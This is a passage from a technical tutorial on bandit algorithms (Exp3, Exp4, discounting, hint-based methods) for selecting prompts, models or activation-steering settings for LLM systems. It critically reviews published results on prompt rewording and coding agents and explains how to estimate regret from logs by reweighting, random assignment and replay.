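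A simple way to compete with this rule is to run one copy of Exp3 for billing questions and another for technical ones. Each copy handles 5,000 requests, so the total regret bound rises from 577 to 2 × 408 = 816, but the guaranteed total also rises, from 6,423 to 7,184. With hundreds of categories, though, each copy would get too few requests to learn anything.

*Exp4*, which Auer and colleagues introduced alongside Exp3, learns from all the requests together. It compares *policies*, which are rules that read the request and name a prompt. The company writes a list of N policies before the run, and for each request the algorithm takes these steps:

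1. Ask every policy which prompt it would use.
2. Give each prompt a probability equal to the share of the total weight held by the policies that named it.
3. Draw a prompt, observe its loss, and divide the loss by the prompt's probability.
4. Add this estimate to the total of every policy that named the drawn prompt.
5. Set each policy's weight to exp(−η × its total).

One answer therefore updates many policies. The proof for Exp3 carries over with N weights in place of K. The noise term stays at ηKT/2, because policies that name the same prompt share one estimate, and the other term becomes (ln N)/η. With the best η, the expected regret against the best policy is at most

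√(2TK ln N).

| Policies compared | N | Bound for 8 prompts and 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 prompts, each used throughout | 8 | 577 |
| Every assignment of prompts to 2 categories | 64 | 816 |
| A list of 1,000 routing rules | 1,000 | 1,051 |
| A list of a million routing rules | 1,000,000 | 1,487 |

Going from 8 policies to a million raises the bound by a factor of only 2.6. Computing time limits the number of policies more, since the plain algorithm consults and updates every policy on every request. The bound also can't be improved much, as *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2026) cites recent lower bounds of order √(KT ln(N/K)).

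The argument requires a finite list of policies. Suppose the program describes each request by a number between 0 and 1, such as its length, and a policy is a cutoff, which can be any number. P1 handles requests at or above the cutoff and P2 handles the rest. An adversary sends a request at 0.5 and tosses a coin to decide which prompt succeeds. If P1 succeeds, the next request is at 0.25, and if P2 succeeds, it is at 0.75. The adversary keeps halving the remaining interval in this way, so there is always some cutoff that would have been right on every request so far. After 10,000 requests, that cutoff earns 10,000, while every learner earns 5,000 on average.

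The adversary must control both the requests and the rewards. Random requests wouldn't keep landing in a shrinking interval. If the rewards followed one fixed rule that changed smoothly with the request, the two prompts would do almost equally well near the cutoff, and mistakes there would add little regret. Dai and colleagues describe adversarial contexts combined with adversarial rewards as intractable for the usual linear models, in which a prompt's score is a weighted sum of the request's features. Using a list of 1,000 cutoffs removes the difficulty, because after about ten halvings no cutoff on the list fits all the results.

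Other methods assume that similar requests have similar scores, so the company doesn't have to write a list of policies. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (Hu, Leung and Farnia, 2025) presents an algorithm that chooses among generative models, such as image generators, based on the user's prompt. For each model, the algorithm fits a function that predicts the score on a new prompt from results on similar ones, then adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB does. In experiments on producing images from text and text from images, a faster version identified the best model for different types of prompt. The fitted function is useful only while the relationship between prompt and score stays the same.

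Dai and colleagues study search engines that send each query to one of several embedding models, which match queries to products. They look for a class of policies between always using the same model and choosing freely for each query. Under their assumptions, a model's expected reward is roughly a quadratic function of the query's features, so they let the probability of choosing model m be proportional to exp(qᵀW_m q), where q is the list of features and W_m is a table of weights to learn. On 97,345 difficult shopping queries with 8 models, they measured how far the best policy of each kind falls short of choosing the best model for each query.

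| Best policy of each kind | Shortfall, all queries | Shortfall, queries with negations |
|---|---|---|
| One model for every query | 0.035 | 0.134 |
| Linear score in the features | 0.030 | 0.054 |
| Quadratic score in the features | 0.011 | 0.011 |

These figures are what a policy of each kind could achieve if someone already knew the best weights. For a program that learns the weights as it goes, Dai and colleagues prove a bound of order s√(MT), ignoring logarithms, where M is the number of models and s measures the complexity of their internal representations. The bound covers a simplified form of regret, and they leave bounding the exact form as an open problem. Their "policy regret" is the shortfall against a class of policies on the same queries. Unlike the policy regret of Arora, Dekel and Tewari, it doesn't account for how the queries might have changed if the program had made other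 choices.

Conversations raise that problem because an answer shapes the next question. In *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits Under Unstructured Context Evolution*, Poon, Dai and colleagues choose a model at each step of a conversation and assume that the way one message leads to the next can't be learned. Their algorithm uses LinUCB, a form of UCB that predicts each arm's score as a weighted sum of request features. They prove that its *myopic regret* is sublinear, meaning that on average the learner eventually does nearly as well as the best choice for each message as it stands. If a choice resolves nothing now and confuses the customer for the next three messages, myopic regret counts only one mistake. Like ordinary regret, it ignores how a choice affects later messages.

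### The best prompt changes over time

Exp3.S bounds switching regret, which is measured against a benchmark that changes arms, but the bound is large at 10,000 requests. A common alternative is to *discount* old data. At each request, the program multiplies the weight of every past result by a factor slightly below 1, so recent results dominate the averages.

Taberner-Miller's ParetoBandit uses a discount factor of 0.997, so a result from 333 requests ago counts 37% as much as a new one, and a result from 1,000 requests ago counts 5%. Suppose again that P1 has answered a million requests at 70% and drops to 40%. Its discounted average falls to 60% after 135 more uses, whereas an undiscounted average would take 500,000.

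A short memory also makes the averages noisier. If 8 prompts share the traffic equally, a factor of 0.997 leaves each with the equivalent of about 83 results, and the estimated difference between a 70% and a 60% prompt has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. More data doesn't help, because old results fade as fast as new ones arrive. If the prompts' success rates never change, the learner keeps making mistakes equally often, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

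ParetoBandit combines discounting with LinUCB and a limit on spending. For each model it computes

(predicted score) + (bonus for uncertainty) − (λ_c + λ_t) × (cost on a scale from 0 to 1),

and uses the model with the highest result. The prediction comes from 26 features of the request. The bonus grows while a model goes unused, up to about 14 times its normal size, so the program eventually tries every affordable model again. The number λ_c is a fixed weight on cost. The other weight, λ_t, rises when recent spending per request exceeds the operator's ceiling and falls when spending is below it. Whenever λ_t is above 0, the program also excludes the most expensive models outright.

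Taberner-Miller tested this on 1,824 benchmark questions with three models whose prices differed by a factor of 530. In one experiment, the score of the mid-priced model, Mistral-Large, dropped by about 18% for 608 questions while its price stayed the same. With a moderate budget, the system reduced Mistral-Large's share of the traffic only from 71% to 50%, partly because the better model cost about 28 times as much. When Mistral-Large's quality returned, its share rose only to 54%, and the average score over the last 608 questions was 0.863, compared with 0.885 before the drop.

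In a second experiment, the price of the best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, fell sharply for 608 questions and then went back up. With the tightest budget, the system used the lower price to raise its average score by 0.071, and its spending in the last phase stayed within 4% of the ceiling. A version with discounting but no spending control spent 5.5 times the ceiling in that phase, because discounting increases LinUCB's uncertainty about every model, which leads it to try the expensive ones.

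ParetoBandit's changes to the standard method break the assumptions of the existing regret proofs. Its experiments replayed stored scores with artificial changes, so they didn't test late or missing feedback.

### Which method for which problem

| Situation | Method | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the released prompt matters | Sequential halving | Chance of naming a worse prompt falls exponentially with the number of test calls | Success rates may change after the test |
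| Success rates are stable | UCB or Thompson sampling | Regret of order ln T | Reacts slowly to a change after a long run |
| Success rates may or may not be stable | Tsallis-INF | Order ln T with stable gaps, √(KT) otherwise | Covers only average regret |
| Every prompt can answer every input | Hedge | √(T ln K / 2) | K − 1 of every K answers go unused |
| The best prompt depends on the request | Exp4 | √(2TK ln N) against N policies | Needs a list of policies in advance |
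| The best prompt changes a few times | Exp3.S | Order √((S+1)KT) for S changes, up to logarithms | Large bound in short runs, and S must be known |
| The best prompt changes often | Discounting, as in ParetoBandit | None for ParetoBandit | Never settles, even if the changes stop |
| New candidates keep arriving | StageRoute | Order T^(2/3) | Assumes stable average scores |
| A choice affects the next few rewards | Exp3 in batches | Policy regret of order T^(2/3) | Large bound in short runs |
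| Rewards may follow any sequence, and none of the other rows applies | Exp3-IX | Order √(KT ln K) in a single run, with high probability | Competes only with the best fixed prompt |

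## Two systems that were built and tested

### EXPO: rewording the prompt of an agent that learns as it goes

Kong and colleagues presented EXPO at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference and have since revised it. EXPO works on agents that look for a solution by trial and error. Their main example is OPRO, a 2024 method in which a language model proposes solutions to a numerical problem, receives their scores, and proposes again. Each request to the model contains a description of the task, an instruction about what to produce next, and exemplars, which are the 20 best solutions so far with their scores. OPRO keeps the wording of the description and instruction fixed.

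The exemplars cause the score drift mentioned at the start. They go from five poor solutions at the first iteration to 20 good ones by iteration 40, so the same wording scores higher late in the run.

An arm in EXPO is a description paired with an instruction. GPT-4 rewrote the original description 100 times and the original instruction 100 times, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs with the originals included. The list is complete before the run starts. Each iteration then has these steps:

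1. Combine the current pair with the exemplars and ask the model for eight solutions. Seven use a setting that makes the model's output vary. The eighth uses the most predictable setting, and its score counts as the pair's score.
2. Convert the pair into embeddings and store them with the score.
3. Train a small neural network on all the pairs used so far, so that it predicts a score from the embeddings.
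4. Use the network to predict a score for each of the 10,201 pairs, and add each prediction to that pair's running total.
5. Draw the next pair with probability proportional to exp(η × total).
6. Choose the exemplars by OPRO's usual rule and start again.

Only step 5 comes from Exp3.

A second version, EXPO-ES, also chooses which exemplars to show and in what order. In each iteration it draws 256 random sequences from the 30 best solutions, adds one sequence made by OPRO's rule, and chooses among the 257 with a second network and a second set of exponential weights. The candidates are new each time, so they have no running totals. The ninth prompt, which joined the running example at request 6,000, had the same problem. EXPO-ES saves every network it has trained, uses each one to predict a score for the new sequence, and adds up the predictions to replace the missing total.

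### What EXPO improved

| Test | Model | Runs of each setting | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the slope and intercept of a line, 50 iterations | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5 | EXPO beats OPRO, and EXPO-ES beats EXPO |
| Travelling salesman with 10, 15 or 20 cities, 100 to 300 iterations | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | EXPO beats OPRO, and EXPO-ES does about as well as EXPO |
| Bandit with 4 or 5 buttons, 100 presses | GPT-4-Turbo | 6 | Both versions have lower regret than the original prompts |
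| Write an instruction for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems | GPT-4-Turbo writes, Qwen-2.5-7B answers | 3 | EXPO beats OPRO, and EXPO-ES beats EXPO |

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. In the bandit test, the language model is the learner, and EXPO rewords the prompt that explains how to press the buttons. The baseline for this test is a pair of hand-written prompts from earlier work.

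Kong and colleagues show most of these results as curves, so it is hard to say exactly how large the gains are. The clearest numbers come from a regression task where the true line has slope 2 and intercept 30. The table shows how many seconds each method took to bring the mean squared error below a threshold.

| | 100 | 50 | 25 | 10 | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | 64 | 170 | never | never | 731 |
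| EXPO | 95 | 207 | 263 | 351 | 1,646 |

They describe EXPO as much more efficient than OPRO. That is true for the two strict thresholds, which OPRO never reached. OPRO reached the loose ones sooner, and EXPO's full run took more than twice as long. (A one-variable regression also has an exact solution by formula. The task tests the search method and has no practical use.)

OPRO's original prompt may have put it at a disadvantage. The prompt lists past solutions in descending order of score, but lower scores are better, so the best solution comes last. GPT-4 often mistook the first solution for the best when it reworded this prompt, and GPT-3.5 may have made the same mistake when solving the tasks. Kong and colleagues wrote an enhanced OPRO prompt that removes the ambiguity, and EXPO beat that version too.

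Kong and colleagues also compared EXPO with three general prompt optimisers on the regression tasks, and all three did worse. The best, INSTINCT, uses a bandit method that assumes fixed success rates, and it also did worse than EXPO on the travelling salesman tasks. They conclude that methods that assume fixed rates are unsuitable when scores drift. This may be right, but the optimisers differ from EXPO in more than this assumption. A cleaner test would keep EXPO's candidates and network and replace only step 5 with a rule that assumes fixed rates.

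Some of the winning prompts are strange. One for the bandit test asks the model to aim at "optimizing total accumulated cashbacks during several phases of these 100 spatial temporalities". Another tells it that the numbers it has to output are z-scores, when they should be probabilities. GPT-4-Turbo may play better with such text, but a run of 100 iterations can try at most 1% of the pairs, and a prompt could easily win by luck. However, when Kong and colleagues reran OPRO with EXPO's final pair throughout, OPRO improved dramatically, so at least some of the rewordings do help.

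### How far EXPO is from Exp3

EXPO has no importance weighting, the step that keeps Exp3's estimated totals right on average. Its network learns from raw scores and isn't given the iteration at which each score arrived.

Suppose all 10,201 pairs are equally good, and the score of whichever pair is in use rises steadily from 0.5 at iteration 1 to 0.9 at iteration 50 as the exemplars improve. EXPO uses pair A at iteration 5 and gets a score of 0.53, then uses pair B at iteration 45 and gets 0.86. A network that fits these scores predicts 0.33 more for B than for A, and step 4 adds that difference to B's lead at every later iteration. The improvement would do no harm under Exp3, because a round in which every pair would score 0.86 adds the same amount, on average, to every pair's total.

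This matters because drifting scores are the reason for using an adversarial bandit here. EXPO takes the random draw from Exp3 but leaves out the estimate that makes Exp3 robust to drift. It may therefore credit the agent's improvement to whichever wording was in use at the time.

Kong and colleagues tried giving the network the exemplars as an extra input, which might have let it separate the effect of a good prompt from that of a good history. The results were no better, which they attribute to the larger input making the network harder to train. The standard network already has about 9.4 million weights and, in the regression task, at most 50 scores to learn them from. For the more than 99% of pairs that EXPO never tries, the prediction depends entirely on how similar their embeddings are to those of pairs it did try.

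The learning rate η also has a different meaning in EXPO. For regression and the travelling salesman, EXPO sets η to 100, so a pair whose predicted score is 0.01 higher than another's in each of ten iterations becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to be drawn. Hedge, which sees every true score, would use a rate of about 1.2 for 50 rounds and 10,201 arms. The comparison is rough because EXPO rescales its scores by a constant that may squeeze them into a narrow range. EXPO also uses rewards without the uniformly random choices that the reward version of Exp3 needs. In the version that Seldin gives as an exercise, η is also the fraction of choices made uniformly at random, so it cannot exceed 1.

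A low rate η of 10 and a high rate of 1,000 both generally did worse than the standard 100. With 10 cities, 1,000 did better than 10 because the program settled quickly on a good prompt. With 20 cities, 10 did better than 1,000, and Kong and colleagues suggest that more exploration helped the program escape a poor local solution. Exp3's formula for η would also give a lower rate for the 20-city runs, which are three times as long, but only by a factor of 1.7. The most informative setting would be a rate of 0, which picks a random rewording at every iteration. The result would show how much of the gain comes from variety in the prompts and how much from learning which prompts work.

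The paper gives no regret bound for EXPO in its main text or appendix, although its limitations section mentions "the regret bounds" and the assumptions they need, such as bounded rewards and a fixed list of candidates. The only statistical proof in the appendix concerns the score used in the bandit test. Exp3's own bound would not help either, because for 10,201 arms and 50 iterations it is 3,068, and it falls below the length of the run only after about 188,000 iterations.

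The score in the bandit test has a problem of its own. At each press the language model states a probability for every button, and the prompt's score is the average reward the buttons have given so far, weighted by those probabilities. An untried button counts as 0. The paper prints an example history of five presses:

| Button | Presses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 0.5 |
| Green | 1 | 0 |
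| Red | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow | 0 | none, counts as 0 |
| Purple | 1 | 0 |

A prompt scores 1 if it makes the model press red with certainty, 0.3 if it spreads the probability evenly across the buttons, and 0.5 if it puts all the probability on blue. In the harder version of the test, blue is the best button, with a 60% chance of a reward against 40% for the others. The score therefore favours prompts that make the model commit to a button after an early lucky success. Kong and colleagues prove that the score is right on average once the model has tried every button, but their proof assumes that each button's average is unbiased. If the model stops pressing a button after bad luck, that button's average stays too low.

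Finally, the agent's state depends on the prompts EXPO used before. If a wording produces a good solution at iteration 3, that solution stays among the exemplars and helps every later wording. Low ordinary regret would therefore be weak evidence of how a single wording would have done from the start, which is the comparison used in policy regret. The rerun of OPRO with EXPO's final pair comes closest to measuring this, because the gap between its curve and EXPO's curve is an estimate of the policy regret against that pair.

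All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. A better model may misread a clumsy prompt less often, which would leave less to gain from rewording. Bandit methods can still help newer agents when the arms differ by more than wording. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a contextual bandit to choose, for each task, whether an agent works without its memory, reads past cases, reads general guidance, or first writes new guidance from past cases. At the first attempt, GPT-5.2 solved 52.8% of the 500 real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified without memory, 61.8% with the best fixed way of using memory, and 64.8% with the bandit. On a set of programming exercises with DeepSeek-V4-pro, however, the bandit did worse than the same fixed method, reaching at best 44.1% against 49.6%.

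### Steering a coding agent with Exp3

*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses Exp3, with its importance weights, as the baseline for the method it proposes. The arms are settings of *activation steering*, which changes the numbers passing between a model's layers while the model runs.

The steering method comes from *TACT* (Sui, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They found that coding agents on long tasks tend either to keep reasoning about information they already have or to keep calling tools without taking in the results. Two directions in the model's activations separate these states from normal work fairly well, and TACT pulls the activations back when they go too far along either direction. One variant, Cap, cuts off anything beyond a limit k, and the other, Gate, moves the activations towards the limit by a fraction λ.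 Luan and colleagues tried eight values of k for Cap and eight of λ for Gate, so K is 8 in each test.

An agent works on one task for between 10 and more than 200 turns, each consisting of a piece of reasoning and a tool call. Tests show whether it succeeded only at the end, so Exp3 treats the whole task as one round, as recommended earlier for conversations. Each task starts from its own copy of the code, so one task's setting doesn't affect the next.

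The paper's model gives every turn a reward between 0 and 1 and reveals the sum R at the end of the task. Exp3's loss for a task with L turns is L − R. Luan and colleagues don't say how they convert a pass or a failure into R. If a pass earns 1 for every turn, a success after 200 turns counts 20 times as much as one after 10. If a pass earns 1 in total, the loss on a 100-turn task is 99 for a success and 100 for a failure, so Exp3 treats the two almost the same.

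The baseline isn't given the task lengths in advance, so it uses a doubling trick based on the squared lengths. With tasks of equal length, it restarts from equal shares after tasks 1, 3, 6, 11, 20, 37 and 70. In a run of 89 tasks, nothing learned in the first 70 carries over to the last 19.

### Using hints within a task

The new method can change the setting at every turn. Before each turn, it computes a *hint* for each setting, a prediction of that setting's reward. It can do this without running the model eight times, because it can calculate where each setting would move the activations. The hint is close to 1 when the activations would land well inside the normal range and close to 0 when they would land far outside it.

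The method keeps a score for each setting and works as follows:

1. At the start of a task, draw a random number ξ for each setting from the exponential distribution, and keep these numbers for the whole task.
2. At each turn, add to each setting's score its hints from the task so far, plus its current hint multiplied by the number of the turn. Compute the probabilities p from the results.
3. Use the setting with the smallest ξ/p.
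4. When the task ends, subtract the hints of the settings actually used from R. The remainder is the amount by which the hints were wrong.
5. If the agent used one setting for the entire task, divide the remainder by the probability of that happening and add it to the setting's score. If the setting changed, make no correction, because nobody can tell which turn deserves the credit.
6. Add each setting's hints from the task to its score.

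Step 3 selects each setting with exactly probability p, since the smallest of several exponential variables falls to each in proportion to its rate. Keeping the same ξ makes a change of setting rare, so step 5 has enough tasks to learn from. In step 2, the probabilities are those for which

score(k) + α/√p(k) + β/p(k)

is the same for every setting k. The α term is the one in Tsallis-INF. The β term, with β equal to 6 times the longest possible task, stops the probabilities from moving quickly.

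With α tuned to the accuracy of the hints, Luan and colleagues prove that regret against the best fixed setting is of order

√(KV) + KL ln(1 + T/(KL)),

where T is now the total number of turns, L is the longest possible task, and V adds up the squared errors of the hints, with each task's errors multiplied by its length. For each turn V counts the error of the worst hint among the eight. A second version of the method, which they tested on real agents, doesn't need to know V. It watches how fast a quantity in the proof grows and restarts with a larger α when it passes a threshold. This puts an extra logarithm in the second term of the bound.

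With 100 tasks of 100 turns each and the worst hint off by 0.1 at every turn, V is 10,000 and √(KV) is 283. The corresponding figure for Exp3 with one setting per task is √(K ln K × 100 × 100²), or about 4,080, whatever the hints are. But the new bound also has a second term of about 2,080, which removes most of the advantage in a run this short.

The lower bound shows that the dependence on K and V can't be improved. In the proof, every hint is 1/2 and therefore useless. All settings share a random level of reward that changes from task to task, and one hidden setting gives slightly more than the others. The learner sees only task totals, and the shared level hides the small advantage. Any learner has regret of at least √(KV)/32 on some sequence, even if it switches settings within a task and knows V in advance. With the figures above, this bound is about 9 turns' worth of reward.

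The upper bound is informative only with far more tasks than the experiments had. With the constants from the proof and perfect hints, the tuned method's bound exceeds the total number of turns unless there are at least 281 tasks, all of the maximum length.

### The resolve rates

Luan and colleagues tested the methods with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The fixed settings are the ones TACT's designers had reported as best.

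| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal-Bench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.0% | 28.1% | 25 |
| Fixed setting, Cap | 62.0% | 32.6% | 29 |
| Fixed setting, Gate | 57.0% | 30.3% | 27 |
| Exp3, Cap | 62.0% | 31.5% | 28 |
| Exp3, Gate | 58.0% | 27.0% | 24 |
| Hint method, Cap | 65.0% | 34.8% | 31 |
| Hint method, Gate | 63.0% | 32.6% | 29 |

Exp3 did no better than a fixed setting overall. Across four comparisons, it tied once, won by one point once, and lost twice on Terminal-Bench, by one task and by three. The hint method came first in all four, beating the fixed setting by two to six points.

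On Terminal-Bench, one task is worth 1.1 points, so the hint method leads the fixed setting by only two tasks for each variant. The paper lists SWE-bench Verified as having 500 tasks, but all seven rates on it are whole percentages. With 500 tasks, rates come in steps of 0.2 points, and the chance that all seven would be whole numbers is about 1 in 78,000. The experiment probably used about 100 of the tasks, in which case a three-point difference is only three tasks.

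The table has one figure per method and no error ranges. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points even when the agent was unchanged. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs on all 500 tasks. Leads of two to six points from one run on fewer tasks are therefore weak evidence.

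Exp3's regret bound gives no reason to expect better results from it here. For 8 arms and 89 rounds, the bound is 54 tasks, nearly twice the number that the better fixed setting solved. For 100 tasks, the bound is 58.

The hint method may also have learned little during these runs. On Terminal-Bench, β is 6 × 128 = 768 and α starts at about 2,170. Suppose one setting earned 0.1 more per turn than each of the others, and all 89 tasks ran to the limit of 128 turns. Its score would end 1,139 above theirs, and the formula in step 2 would raise its probability from 12.5% to only 14%. Noise in the corrections could add or remove a few percentage points. The hints also have little influence within a task. The proof shows that they can't move any probability by more than a fifth of its value at the start of the task, and that the agent keeps a single setting for the whole task at least two thirds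 of the time.

If the experiment used the values that the algorithm prescribes, the hint method was therefore close to picking one of the eight settings at random for each task. In that case, its lead might come from luck, or from the eight settings being better on average than the one reported as best. Running each of the eight for the whole test would help explain the lead, and would also give the result for the best fixed arm, which the table lacks.

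The paper's own simulations gave a similar result. With rewards generated so that one setting was always best by 0.15 per turn, the hint method overtook the doubling version of Exp3 after about 50,000 turns, or about 775 tasks at the simulated average of 64.5 turns per task. After 100 million turns, the hint method's regret was 55,500, compared with 843,000 for the doubling version and 287,500 for a version of Exp3 tuned with knowledge of the task lengths.

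The hints contributed less than the theory suggests. In the simulations, the version tested on real agents had almost the same regret with perfect hints as with random ones, so its advantage there must come mainly from the α and β terms and the steady gap between the settings. A program that always followed the highest hint would have no regret if the hints were perfect.

The hints used for the real agent have another weakness. For Cap, lowering the limit k never moves the activations further from the middle of the normal range. If that range is symmetric and the same for all eight candidates, the lowest k gets the highest hint at every turn, or ties for it. The hints then can't indicate that an agent should investigate longer when diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, even though Luan and colleagues give this kind of case as a reason for changing the setting during a task. They acknowledge that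 normal-looking activations may not lead to a solved task.

### Whether switching could help at all

To show that no fixed setting is enough, Luan and colleagues ran five Gate settings on four SWE-bench tasks, once each.

| λ | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
| 0.5 | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
| 1.0 | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
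| 1.5 | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |
| 2.0 | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
| Best choice for each task | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |

Choosing the best setting for each task solves three tasks, and the best fixed setting solves two, but five identical settings would probably give similar results. Suppose every setting had a 60% chance of solving task 3 and a 20% chance of solving task 4, the success rates in the table. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds would then be 99% for task 3 and 67% for task 4. Choosing the best setting for each task would solve 2.7 tasks on average, while any one setting would solve 1.8. The results on task 3 also look like chance, since weak and strong steering succeeded and the settings in between failed.

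Even if the settings do differ, the theorem bounds regret against the best fixed setting, while this study is about the best setting for each task. No learner can guarantee sublinear regret against that second benchmark. A method that chooses per task would need some information about the task beforehand, as in a contextual bandit.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards, the hints and the length of every task are fixed before the learner makes its random draws. In a coding task, they depend on those draws. The setting at turn 5 affects which file the agent opens, and so what it knows at turn 6, what its activations look like, and how many turns it needs. Sui and colleagues report that the steering method, TACT, cut the number of steps to a solution by up to 26%, which contradicts the assumption about length.

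The error affects the method's estimates. In step 5, the correction for a setting uses the hints from a task in which the agent used that setting throughout. In step 6, every setting receives the hints computed along the path the agent actually took. If a setting would have led the agent down a different path, its hints would also have been different, and the correction no longer cancels the error in the hints on average. Exp3 with one setting per task avoids this problem because it compares only complete attempts, each made under a single setting.

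## Measuring regret and judging a claim about it

The coding-agent study reported how many tasks each method solved, but not how many the best of its eight settings would have solved alone, so a reader can't compute its regret. A company choosing among prompts has the same gap in its own records. It knows its learner's total exactly, because it has a score for each of the 10,000 requests. It doesn't know any single prompt's total, because each request was answered under only one prompt. The company can only measure an estimated regret,

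R̂ = max_i Ĝ(i) − G(learner),

where Ĝ(i) estimates what prompt i would have earned on all 10,000 requests. It can get Ĝ(i) by reweighting its log, by assigning some traffic at random, or by answering old requests again.

### Reweighting the log

If the program stored the probability of each draw, the company can apply Exp3's importance weighting to the rewards:

Ĝ(i) = Σ x(i, t) / p(i, t), summed over the requests that prompt i answered.

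The estimate is right on average as long as every prompt keeps a probability above 0, as *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) shows for estimates of this kind. But it can be very noisy. In the example with one prompt at 70% and seven at 60%, Exp3 ends the run with about 0.07% of the traffic on each worse prompt. If one of those prompts then resolves a request, that one success adds about 1,400 to its estimated total.

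A common remedy is to cap the weights, replacing 1/p with the smaller of 1/p and some number M. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (2020) gives this formula for rewards that drift, and warns that the cap lowers the variance by underestimating the reward. In a regret calculation, the cap underestimates the prompts the learner rarely used. With M = 40, a prompt that resolves 70% of requests but is chosen with probability 0.0125 appears to resolve 35%. The benchmark may then be too low, which makes the learner's regret look smaller than it is.

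### Assigning some traffic at random

The company can instead choose a fixed share of requests at random throughout the run and pick a prompt uniformly at random for each one. With a share of 10% and 8 prompts, each prompt has a probability of at least 0.1/8 = 0.0125 of being used on any request.

The noise in the reweighted total is then limited. In one round, the estimate for prompt i is x/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is x²(1/p − 1). For x = 1 and p = 0.0125 this is 79. Over 10,000 rounds the variances add up to 790,000, which gives a standard error of 889 requests, or 0.089 per request. Exp3's bound is 577 requests, or 0.058 per request, so the log may not be enough to confirm that regret stayed within the bound. Running more rounds doesn't help, because the error and the bound per request both shrink in proportion to 1/√T.

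The random share can also serve as a small experiment of its own:

Ĝ(i) = T × (average reward of prompt i within the random share).

The average is less noisy because it divides by the number of times the prompt was used, not the expected number. If prompt i gets 140 random requests instead of the expected 125, the reweighted total is about 12% too high, while the average is unaffected. The table shows the largest possible standard errors for 10,000 requests, and the reward lost in the 70% and 60% example.

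| Traffic assigned at random | Error of reweighted total, per request | Error of average within the random share | Resolutions given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.089 | 0.044 | 88 |
| 20% | 0.062 | 0.031 | 175 |
| 50% | 0.039 | 0.019 | 438 |
| 100% | 0.026 | 0.013 | 875 |

Even with the better estimate, a 10% share gives a 95% margin of about 0.087 either way, which is still wider than the bound.

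The company can use the random share more efficiently if it already suspects which prompts are best. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) finds that the choice of probabilities greatly affects accuracy, and that uniform probabilities can give very poor estimates from small samples. If three prompts are contenders, splitting 8% of the traffic among them and 2% among the other five lowers the contenders' error from 0.044 to 0.030. The error for the other five rises to about 0.08, so the company could easily miss an improvement in one of them.

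Calculating the margin carelessly can hide this noise. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, studied the choice of marketing messages at an online marketplace. They used the bootstrap, which resamples the log many times and recomputes the estimate each time. The spread of the recomputed values shows the uncertainty. An interval for the mean of these values shrinks as the number of resamples grows, even though the log contains no more information. With 1,000 resamples, it is about 32 times too narrow. They warn that such an interval can make every candidate look significantly better when none is.

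### Answering old requests again

*Replay* fills in the missing entries of the reward table. The company takes a random sample of n logged requests, answers each one with every prompt, and scores the answers:

Ĝ(i) = (T/n) × (total score of prompt i on the n requests).

Replaying 1,000 requests takes 7,000 extra answers if the company keeps the original ones, and the standard error is at most 0.015 per request. That is a third of the error from the 10% random share, and no customer receives a worse answer. Replaying all 10,000 requests takes 70,000 extra answers and completes the table. The company can then run the learner on the table hundreds of times to see how much its regret varies.

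In bandit research, "replay" often means a method that needs no new answers. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) describe it in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. They run a new learner through a log in which every choice was uniformly random, keep the events where the learner's choice matches the logged one, and skip the rest without updating the learner. With 8 prompts, about one event in eight matches, so testing a learner over 10,000 rounds takes about 80,000 logged requests.

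Li and colleagues prove that the result is unbiased if the events are independent draws from one fixed distribution. That assumption rules out the kind of change that would lead someone to choose an adversarial bandit. Skipping seven of every eight events also makes the world appear to change eight times as fast. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) suggests that this "time acceleration" is probably why a simple method resembling UCB won a news-recommendation contest scored by replay.

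### When replayed scores are wrong

Replay gives wrong totals when a request depends on what came before it. If P8 confused a customer in the first message, replaying P1 on the second message tests how well P1 repairs P8's mistake. The result measures only ordinary regret, which Kim and colleagues call external regret. To measure policy regret, each prompt has to process every request in order, starting from the first, with its own copy of the agent's memory. The company then can't sample 1,000 requests, because request 5,000 depends on the notes from the previous 4,999. Conversations are harder still because a logged customer replied to a message that the new prompt may never send, so the company would have to simulate the customer.

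The model may also have changed since the log was made. A replay in December tests the prompts on December's model, and they may rank differently there than on June's. The company can check for a change by also replaying the original prompt. If its average on 1,000 requests differs from the logged average by more than about 4 percentage points, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Finally, the original customers can't rate the new answers, so a model usually grades them, and it may prefer different prompts than customers do. If the learner's total comes from customers and the benchmark from a model, the difference between them mixes regret with disagreement between graders, so the same grader should score both.

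### The largest of eight noisy estimates

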